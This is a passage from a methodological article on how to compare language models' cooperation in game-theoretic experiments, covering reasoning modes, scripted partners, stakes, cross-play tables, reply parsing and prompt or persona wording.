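| Cooperates after the partner defected | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| How often the partner had just cooperated | 50% | 72% |

Both models respond strongly to what their partner just did, and Opus had more cooperative partners. Combining the rows gives a cooperation rate after the first round of about 37% for Haiku and 68% for Opus, a gap of roughly 31 points. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate would have been about 51%, which would narrow the gap to 17 points. If Opus had met cooperation only as often as Haiku did, the gap would have been 12 points. These adjustments may go too far, because some partners cooperate only with models that cooperate first, so Opus's own behavior partly explains why its partners cooperated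 more. Giving every model the same partners would make the correction unnecessary.

This objection does not undermine the two ends of the ranking. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner cooperated, so more cooperative partners would hardly have changed its rate. Among the nine models that faced only scripted partners, each of the four Claude models cooperated more than any of the other five, so there may well be a real difference between developers.

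### Why recent models defect in CoopEval

The baseline experiment in *CoopEval* seems to contradict all this. Five models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning, played one-shot versions of four social dilemmas. Every recent model defected nearly always, usually in 100% of cases. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and it still kept its endowment about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

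The choice of models can't be the main reason, because both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but tested them differently. In Affonso's games, the two models cooperated 69.0% and 56.8% of the time, respectively.

Affonso's players met the same partner for ten rounds, so cooperating early could earn them more points later, which isn't possible in a one-shot game. When CoopEval moved the same models from one-shot to repeated games, their average payoff rose from 7% to 59% of the way between everyone defecting and everyone cooperating. CoopEval also told every model to maximise its own points. Affonso's sample prompt lists the payoffs and asks for a choice but gives no goal, so a model was freer to fall back on its habits.

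The last round of Affonso's games helps tell these two explanations apart, because nobody can retaliate after it, just as in a one-shot game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. For these models, repetition seems to explain nearly everything. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated 32.2% of the time in the last round, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 56.9% of the time. Perhaps they would have defected too if the prompt had told them to maximise their points, or perhaps they keep cooperating with a partner that has treated them well.

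An experimenter could settle this by running the same models in one-shot and repeated games, each with and without a selfish goal. The two studies cover all of these combinations except the one-shot game without a selfish goal. The experimenter would also need to hold other settings equal, such as the partners and the amount of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran with a low level of reasoning in CoopEval and with none in Affonso's study. Until then, a result such as "Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates 69% of the time" needs to be reported with the settings used.

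### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Both groups multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, but in one, members could also use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The prompts did not suggest any goal.

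| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
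| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every standard model. The five reasoning rows cover only three models, because o3-mini appears at three levels of effort. If the seven models were independent and reasoning made no difference, the three reasoning models would take the bottom three places one time in 35. This is some evidence that reasoning matters, but the models are not independent, because all three reasoning models came from OpenAI within a few months. The developer alone can't explain the gap, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are also OpenAI models, but size, date or post-training could.

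Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the details of the game. For Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, they changed the multiplier, the cost and effect of punishment, and the endowment, and rewrote the prompt as a story about a community project, with one run per condition. When the game's numbers changed, Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment and o1-mini between 7% and 50%. This is good evidence that Llama-3.3-70B contributes more than o1-mini under many conditions, but the check included no additional models, so it can't strengthen the claim about reasoning models in general.

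The three o3-mini rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because only the reasoning effort changes, and they show the opposite trend. Average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as effort increased. These figures don't establish that reasoning makes o3-mini more cooperative, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run that went badly in other respects. Agents in that run earned 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anything. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought them to about 47.5, and rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the missing 10 or so.

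CoopEval's results fit the claim less well, because its standard models defected too. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen-30B, a non-reasoning model, were about as selfish in one-shot games as the models that reasoned. The researchers speculate that developers now train even standard models on reasoning that earlier models wrote. If they're right, the gap that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in early 2025 may reflect a time when developers trained the two kinds of model more differently.

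However, CoopEval can't show that reasoning has no effect, because a model that cooperates 0% of the time without reasoning can't cooperate any less with it. To detect a decrease, a test needs a configuration in which the model cooperates perhaps half the time without reasoning.

The distinction between the two classes is also unclear. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to give its reasoning along with its decision, and CoopEval asked every model to think step by step, except for Gemini run without reasoning. So the "standard" models also reasoned, but in visible text and without special training for it. Anyone who claims that reasoning reduces cooperation needs to specify whether they mean the training, the hidden reasoning or any thinking before the answer.

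### Switch reasoning on and off in the same model

Many developers now sell models whose reasoning the user can turn on or off. This allows a much better experiment, in which the same model plays the same games with the same partners in both modes, so that developer, size and date are all equal. Repeating this with models from several developers shows whether the effect of reasoning is general.

Affonso's data contain two pairs of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extra reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. Both models scored higher on strategic depth with reasoning, but their cooperation barely changed. Affonso also compares DeepSeek-V3 (31.0%) with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (36.6%), but these were trained separately, so that comparison has some of the same problems as GPT-4o against o1-mini.

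These pairs are only weak evidence against a large general effect, as the following calculation shows. Let *d* be the change in a model's cooperation rate when reasoning is switched on. With *K* model families, the estimated effect for the class is the average of the *K* values of *d*, and a 95% interval is that average plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*K*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes and *t* is a multiplier from a standard table that shrinks as *K* grows.

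For Haiku and Gemini, the changes are −0.5 and −2.0 points, averaging −1.25. With only two families, *t* is 12.7, so the interval runs from about −11 to +8 points, even though each rate rests on more than 500 games. With six families and the same spread, *t* would be 2.6 and the interval would run from about −2.4 to −0.1. Once each model's own rate is reasonably precise, a researcher with a fixed budget should therefore usually add more families before adding more runs of each.

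Using three modes instead of two would help: an immediate answer with no explanation, a short visible explanation, and hidden reasoning. Affonso's models wrote visible explanations even with the reasoning mode off, so his pairs show what hidden reasoning adds to visible reasoning, but not what would happen if the model had to answer at once. If a model has several effort levels, testing two or three of them would show whether cooperation changes steadily with effort, as o3-mini's contributions seemed to.

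Comparing a model with reasoning switched on and off also doesn't show whether reasoning training changes the model, because that training affects its behaviour in both modes. Testing this would require versions of the model from before and after the training, and outsiders seldom have access to both.

### Settings to fix and record

Some settings, such as the wording of the history, can be identical for every model, but others can have the same label and still differ. In CoopEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reasoned at "low" effort and Gemini 3 Flash at "medium". Giving all three the same label would not have given them the same amount of thinking, because each developer defines its own levels. The experimenter can either use each model's default, which is what most users get, or try to match the amount of text the models produce while thinking. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter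 reports it.

The settings that matter most are:

- The dated version of the model, the company that hosted it and the dates of the runs. The GPT-4o in CoopEval is the version of May 2024, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the version of August 2024. They list DeepSeek-V3 under a name with no date, which makes it harder to know exactly what ran.
- The reasoning effort, together with how much text the model actually spent on reasoning.
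- The temperature. Affonso and the CoopEval researchers used 1 throughout. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used 1 for their standard models but list no temperature for the reasoning models, which ran on internal settings. A temperature of zero would not solve this, since it doesn't guarantee identical replies.
- The output limit, meaning the longest reply the software allows. Hidden reasoning often counts towards it, so a limit that is generous for a standard model may cut off a reasoning model before it reaches a decision. Affonso allowed 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) for standard models and 16,384 for reasoning models.
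- The memory format, meaning what a player sees of earlier rounds and how the prompt presents it.
- The rule for replies that the software can't read.

A minor version change can affect cooperation as much as a change of developer. In Affonso's games, GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time against the same scripted partners. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. A ranking that lists "GPT-5" or "Gemini 3" without the exact version is therefore of little use.

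A company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects nearly twice as often. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 mini 6.3%, so defection rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. Affonso is right to warn about such upgrades, but wrong to say that the new model would defect 33 times as often. That figure comes from dividing GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a different model. Ratios of cooperation rates can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero, so differences in percentage points are safer.

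Each study gives its players a different amount of memory. Affonso's players saw the whole history of the game, CoopEval's saw the last three rounds, and those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw five, including the reasons they had given for their own earlier choices, which might encourage a model to stay consistent. In CoopEval's games with changing partners, models cooperated more when they saw a shorter history, though the length made little difference when partners stayed the same. A model that handles long histories badly could therefore look less cooperative than it would with a shorter history.

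### Replies that the software cannot read

After each turn, a program has to find the model's choice in its reply. Sometimes it can't, because the reply was cut off at the length limit, didn't follow the required format or was a refusal to choose. The rule for handling these replies can change the ranking.

In a made-up example, models A and B each make 1,000 decisions. All of A's replies are readable, and 600 (60%) are cooperative. 80 of B's replies (8%) are unreadable, and 552 of the other 920 (also 60%) are cooperative.

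| Treatment of the 80 unreadable replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Count them as defection | 60.0% | 55.2% |
| Count them as cooperation | 60.0% | 63.2% |

If the software counts unreadable answers as defections, B appears 4.8 points less cooperative than A only because it is worse at following the format. In a repeated game, one misread answer can lead to real defections, because a partner that copies B's last move will defect in response, and B may then retaliate.

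Leaving unreadable replies out is usually better, but it assumes that B would have cooperated in those cases as often as in the rest. That could be false if, for example, B tends to run out of space when deliberating about whether to forgive a partner. The last two rows of the table give the lowest and highest rates B could have had, 55.2% and 63.2%. If A's rate falls between them, the experiment hasn't shown which model cooperates more.

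Discarding the whole game whenever one reply fails can lose much of the data. If 8% of replies fail independently, only 43% of ten-round games will have no failures (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). Affonso excluded trials with unreadable replies, but this did little harm because fewer than 1% failed for any model or game.

When a reply is unusable, a reasonable rule is to ask once more, with the same short format reminder for every model, and to treat the reply as missing if the second attempt also fails. In a repeated game, the experimenter also has to decide in advance what happens after a missing reply, for example ending the game there and keeping the earlier rounds. The results should give each model's failure rate and separate refusals from formatting errors, since a refusal is arguably a choice.

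Misread replies are worse than unreadable ones because nothing flags them. A program that searches for an option's label may record the wrong option if the model discusses both before choosing. CoopEval reduces this risk by requiring a short tag at the end of the message. Whatever the format, someone should read a random sample of perhaps a hundred replies from each model and compare them with what the program recorded.

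## Vary the partners and the stakes

Using the same settings doesn't make a comparison of two models fair if each model plays only with its own copies. Suppose six copies of a model each contribute 2 units to a common pool in every round. The model may contribute 2 units because the group needs exactly that much, or it may do so whatever happens. The record would be the same in both cases, because no player did anything that called for a different response. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change something that should matter, such as the stakes or the partners, and see whether the model's choices change.

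In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the stakes in 3,950 games. They tested one model from each of five developers, choosing models that companies might deploy in large numbers: Grok 4.20 (xAI), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba), GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic).

### A game with a break-even point

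In the collective-risk dilemma, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool and then sees what everyone contributed. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is one random draw for the whole group, and everyone loses everything with probability *p*. Researchers first used this game to study how groups deal with climate change.

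A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). The two payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.5. Paying nothing yields an average of 36 units at a risk of 10%, but only 4 at a risk of 90%. A group that cares about its average payoff should therefore pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units in total when it is above 50%.

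Each model played ten games with five copies of itself at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The basic prompt gave the rules and the full record of payments but no goal, and it stated twice that the target works out at 2 units per round.

| Model | Average paid at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff over all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
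| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's players kept a quarter as much as Gemini's because they continued paying into the pool after it had reached the target. Qwen's groups missed the target. Their players paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them paid nothing in the tenth. Every Qwen group would have reached the target if all six players had paid 2 units again.

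Excluding zero risk, average payments at risk levels above and below the break-even point differed by at most 0.2 units for every model except Grok. In the original experiment with people, which had the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

### Contributing when nothing is at stake

At zero risk, nobody loses anything if the pool falls short. A payment makes the payer poorer and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can justify it. All of the five models except GPT-5.6 Luna paid anyway.

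Zero risk (*p* = 0) gives a much cleaner test than low risk. At *p* = 0.1, a player who strongly dislikes risk might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues calculated that, in a standard economic model, a player with this preference would have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, where zero means indifference to risk. At *p* = 0, both the 20 units and the 40 are certain, so a player's attitude to risk cannot explain choosing 20.

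However, the basic prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, so a model might reasonably have treated the target as its task. The researchers tried a neutral wording, and most models still paid when the risk was zero. They then added a paragraph to the neutral version telling each player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average amount each player paid.

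| Model | No goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, so their earlier payments probably came more from the missing goal than from misunderstanding the game. They still paid as much at 10% risk as at 90%. Only Luna paid little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high. Grok's payments hardly changed.

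The experiment used one phrasing of the selfish goal and had no version with a group goal, so it can't show whether the models responded to being told to be selfish or to having any explicit goal. Running the same games with an instruction to maximise the group's total would settle this.

### Correct answers, unchanged play

A model that passes a comprehension check may still not play accordingly. In a repeat of the basic games at three risk levels, the researchers asked one player in each group whether paying 2 units in every round and reaching the target gives a higher average payoff than paying nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls and kept the answers out of the game.

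Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose. But the players who answered paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. Qwen and Grok mostly answered that keeping the money pays more.

The gap between the models' answers and their choices doesn't prove that they played irrationally. The basic prompt never told them to maximise their average payoff, and a very cautious player could answer correctly and still pay at 10% risk. The questions also left out zero risk, where caution can't explain paying. A better test would ask them at zero risk, in games where the prompt tells the models to maximise their own average payoff.

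### Partners who follow a script

In self-play, a model faces only the situations that its copies create. Scripted partners can create other situations and present the same ones to every model. In 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted partners who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. For each script, they found the best reply by trying all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves.

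If the partners never pay, the model can't reach the target alone and should pay nothing. It should also pay nothing if they always pay 4, because they reach the target without help. Partners who always pay 2 contribute 100 units between them, so the model decides whether the group reaches the target. It should pay 20 units if the risk is above the break-even level and nothing if the risk is below it. Partners who copy the group end up paying 2 in every round, so the best response to them is the same.

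The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimal amount was the fair share. The fair share was optimal in 300 games, so the models succeeded in 62% of the games where their usual behaviour happened to be optimal and in none of the other 700.

That standard is harsh, because the prompt didn't reveal that the partners followed scripts. A sensible player might pay in the early rounds to learn whether the others will cooperate. A fairer measure is how much a model pays once nothing can change the outcome. With partners who always pay 4, the pool is full after the sixth round at the latest. Gemini and Luna paid nothing after that point and Claude paid 1.1 units, but Qwen paid 8.1 and Grok 16.2. With partners who never pay, Qwen and Grok each paid more than 11 units after the target had become impossible. Bad arithmetic could explain some of this waste, since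 the prompt listed every payment but not the total.

The paper's title slightly overstates the case for Claude, Gemini and Luna, which did respond to their partners. Across the games with partners who paid a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half. These models would have looked adaptive in a test that varied only the partners, but most would have looked rigid in one that varied only the risk.

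### One partner who stops a round early

In cross-play, different models play together. The researchers formed six-player groups from every pair of models, with one to five players from one model and the rest from the other, and ran 1,500 games. Groups of six Gemini players had always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

After nine rounds of fair shares, the pool holds 108 units, 12 short of the 120-unit target. If the five Gemini players each add 2 units in the last round but Qwen adds nothing, the group misses the target by 2 units and may lose everything. When the pool was exactly one round of fair shares short of the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%.

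Qwen agents could cause problems even if they were uncommon. If one in ten agents in a large population ran on Qwen and groups formed at random, a Gemini agent would have at least one Qwen agent among its five partners in about 41% of its games (1 − 0.9⁵).

Claude's and Grok's groups coped better with a Qwen player because those models tend to contribute more than they need to. One Grok player helped five Qwen players succeed in most games. Contributing too much puts Grok last in the self-play table, but it protects a group that contains an unreliable partner.

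Ranking models by their earnings within mixed groups rewards free riders. Everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same draw, so whoever contributes less expects to end with more, unless a missed target means certain loss. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, groups of the models selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. A comparison should report the group's success and payoff alongside each model's own earnings.

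### Solo skill and joint work

The players in the collective-risk game can't talk to each other. In many real tasks, partners want the same thing and the difficulty is sharing what they know. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a task of this kind in *The Collaboration Gap*, using six-by-six mazes.

Two agents each saw a map of a maze with about half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents talked freely and had to agree on every move. The score was (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is how far from the exit the agents ended up. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the exit, they score 0.75.

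Every model also solved mazes alone, first with the complete map and then with the two half-maps. The half-map condition is a control, because a model that did worse in a pair than with the complete map might have had trouble combining two maps rather than working with a partner. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and roughly a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all of them did worse again when working with a copy of themselves. Size did not reliably predict performance in pairs either, since Grok-3-mini did better than Grok-3.

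The order of speaking also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The 95% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. In a published example, o3 opened by defining the coordinates and the starting point and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened more vaguely, o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few steps.

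An experiment supports this explanation. When o3 sent only the opening message to a weaker model and was then replaced by another copy of that model, the score still rose substantially. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had started talking helped less, and the later it joined, the less it helped. If one model always speaks first in a comparison, part of its apparent advantage may come from going first.

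A mixed pair's score does not necessarily fall between the scores of the two matched pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

### A different ranking for each role

The effect of the partner is easiest to see when the partners have different jobs. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) uses a video game about defusing a bomb. The Defuser sees and handles the bomb but has no instructions, while the Expert has the manual but can't see the bomb. The researchers tested all 25 combinations of five models on 110 bombs, each with a single puzzle, and stopped the clock while the models were writing. The table gives the percentage of bombs defused.

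| Expert | Defuser: Sonnet 4.6 | Defuser: Gemini 3 Flash | Defuser: GPT-5.2 | Defuser: InternVL 3.5 | Defuser: Qwen3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.9 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 13.6 | 38.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
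| Average | 31.5 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 |

Whether Gemini or GPT-5.2 is the better partner depends on the role. GPT-5.2 is a much better Defuser, but the two are about equal as Experts, with Gemini slightly ahead. When Sonnet is the Defuser, Gemini is the better Expert by 40.9% to 32.7%. A reader who saw only the self-play results, which lie on the diagonal, would miss this and conclude that GPT-5.2 (38.2%) is nearly as good as Sonnet (39.1%) and far better than Gemini (20.9%).

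The choice of Defuser also affects results more than the choice of Expert. Average scores vary by about 23 points across Defusers and about 13 across Experts, and no Expert could make up for InternVL's poor performance as Defuser.

Each pair tried each bomb only once, so small gaps mean little. For example, Sonnet's result with Gemini is only two bombs better than with its own copy.

The choice of partners can even change the conclusion drawn from a solo test. Parekh and colleagues gave a single agent both the bomb and the manual. Most models did better than they had averaged as Defusers across all five Experts. The researchers take this as confirmation that communication itself causes errors, but that average includes games with weak Experts. Compared with play between two copies of the same model, working alone raised the average success rate only from 24.4% to 25.1%. Qwen3.5 gained nearly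 14 points, Gemini lost about 8, and the other three changed by less than 4. For most of these models, weaker partners may account for much of the apparent harm from communication.

### Partners the model has never met

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on a limited supply of hints. Earlier programs trained specifically for the game scored about 24 out of 25 points when paired with copies of themselves but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. One likely reason is that programs that train only with themselves can develop signals that nobody else understands.

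Language models may be less affected by this. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini player in teams with one to four o4-mini players. Averaged over team sizes, teams of only Grok 3 Mini players scored 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini players scored 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between.

This is much milder than the collapse of Gemini's groups, and the rules may explain part of the difference. A Hanabi team earns points card by card, so a strong player can improve the total even if the others are weaker, while a group with a fixed target can fail because of one missing payment. The evidence is also thin. Ramesh and colleagues claim in their abstract that results in mixed teams scale smoothly with model capability, but their experiment covers only one pair of models, and they call it "preliminary evidence" in the relevant section.

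A prompt or agent design can also become too well adapted to the partners its developer used. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested for this. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for social situations such as haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on scenarios and partners they had kept back.

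Some of these tests put copies of the submitted agent in the majority and added a few outsiders, to see whether cooperation would continue. Others put the agent in the minority, where it had to work out how the group behaved and fit in. Some outsiders were uncooperative, so an agent that helped everybody could lose out. The best agents then played each other in a final round.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst to the best possible result, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the designs may have fitted those scenarios too closely. All of the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compares agent designs and can't rank models. Its method also applies to comparing models, and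 anyone who adjusts a prompt during testing should hold back some partners and situations until the prompt is final.

### A design that separates the model from its partners

Self-play is a reasonable place to start because it shows whether a group of copies can succeed. Every model should then play with the same set of scripted partners. A useful set has one partner that always cooperates, one that never does, one that copies the model's last move, and one that cooperates until the final round and then stops, as Qwen did. The experimenter should work out the best reply to each script in advance and separately count any contributions made after the outcome is settled.

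Each script should run at three levels of stakes: one where cooperating helps nobody, one below the break-even point and one above it. With four scripts, this makes 12 conditions per model. A model that cooperates equally in all 12, even at a high rate, is acting out of habit rather than responding to its partner or the stakes.

The third part is a full cross-play table. If the order of play or the role matters, *K* models make *K*² pairings, which is 25 for five models. If neither matters, there are *K*(*K* + 1)/2, or 15. Larger groups have far too many combinations to test. Groups with a single outsider, such as one Qwen among five Geminis, are probably the most informative, and there are *K*(*K* − 1), or 20, of those.

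Within every pairing, each model should start half of the games and take each role equally often. Both orders should use the same mazes or puzzles, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of order. In a six-player game, the outsider should occupy each seat the same number of times, so 12 games are better than ten. Huynh and colleagues kept each model's seats in one fixed block for all ten games of a condition, and acknowledge that this mixes the effect of the partners with that of position.

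Comparisons should also control for luck in the payoffs. The researchers' software used the same ten random draws in every condition, and all ten were below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at a risk of 50% or more lost everything. Among the self-play games that missed the target, 96 ended in disaster, compared with about 69 expected from the risk levels. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring each group on its expected payoff, which is the better choice whenever the experimenter knows the odds.

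Once the table is complete, anyone can calculate a model's expected score with a given pool of partners. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* with partner model *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the share of partners that run on model *j*, the expected score is the sum of *w*ⱼ × *s*ᵢⱼ over all partner models. In this invented example, three models work in pairs, and the numbers are the percentage of tasks the pair completes. "Mostly A" means 80% of partners are A, 10% are B and 10% are C.

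| Model | With A | With B | With C | Equal mix | Mostly A | Mostly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 50 | 40 | 60.0 | **81.0** | 53.0 |
| B | 50 | 70 | **80** | **66.7** | 55.0 | 69.0 |
| C | 40 | **80** | 55 | 58.3 | 45.5 | **73.5** |

A wins easily in self-play (90, against 70 for B and 55 for C) and when most partners are A. B is best in an equal mix. C has the worst self-play score but is the best choice when most partners are B. Only the partner weights change between columns, not how the models behave.

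The formula works for pairs, but in larger groups the experimenter has to measure each combination, because one Qwen player in a group of six can do far more than a sixth of the damage. A company that knows how often its agents will meet each of the others should use those proportions as weights. A researcher who doesn't know them can publish the whole table along with the equal-mix average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

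## Vary the wording, the story and the persona

A comparison that varies the partners and the stakes can still depend on the particular prompt used. If that prompt happens to suit one model, that model will have the same advantage in every pairing. The experimenter therefore has to change the prompt too, and the kind of change matters.

Take this prompt for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma:

> You and another player each choose X or Y without seeing the other's choice. If you both choose X, you get 3 points each. If you both choose Y, you get 1 point each. If your choices differ, whoever chose Y gets 5 points and whoever chose X gets 0.

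| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Two players pick X or Y in secret, and you are one of them. Two Xs earn 3 points each, and two Ys earn 1 each. A player who picks Y against an X gets 5, and the other gets nothing." |
| Framing | "You and an old friend own neighbouring cafés. You each decide in secret whether to keep your prices (X) or undercut the other (Y)." The payoff sentences stay the same. |
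| Persona or goal | "You are a ruthless negotiator who wants to finish with more points than the other player." The rest of the prompt stays the same. |

A paraphrase of a game keeps every rule, payoff and goal, so a model has no good reason to cooperate under one wording and defect under the other.

A framing adds a story or moral language to a game, and a player may reasonably respond to it. For example, a friend is more likely to cooperate than a stranger, and most people care more about a friend's losses. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

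Adding a persona or goal changes what the model is told to do. If a player only wants to finish ahead, two Xs give it no more of a lead (3 − 3 = 0) than two Ys (1 − 1 = 0), and choosing Y can never leave it behind. The game is then no longer a dilemma, and a model that defects is just following the prompt.

### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the layout of a persona, which experimenters often treat as a matter of taste, affects play in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played each other, with 30 runs per condition. Every player had the persona of a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The persona was written as prose, a bulleted list or a small table.

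GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions with the prose version, about 97% with the table and 23.0% with the list. The 95% interval for the drop from prose to list runs from 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points.

The researchers also varied the framing of the game and the format in which players saw earlier rounds. The table below gives changes in the cooperation rate in percentage points. The last two columns give the largest difference between any two versions.

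| Model | Persona: prose to list | Persona: prose to table | Framing | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (could be zero) | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 (could be zero) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 (could be zero) | 13.8 (could be zero) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (could be zero) |

DeepSeek's largest persona effect was 7.7 points, a tenth of Claude's, so a researcher who checked only DeepSeek might have concluded that the format hardly matters.

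Every model therefore needs the same text. Claude's rate fell by 77.7 points, so it was at least 77.7% with prose and at most 22.3% with the list. An experimenter who gave GPT-5.2 the prose persona and Claude the list would have found GPT-5.2 ahead by at least 75 points, but with the formats swapped, Claude would have been ahead by at least 54.

### Were the formats equivalent?

The prompts differ slightly. The prose version ends with an instruction to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". In the list version, this becomes a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive", which is as prominent as the instruction to maximise payoff. A model could reasonably read that as encouragement to defect.

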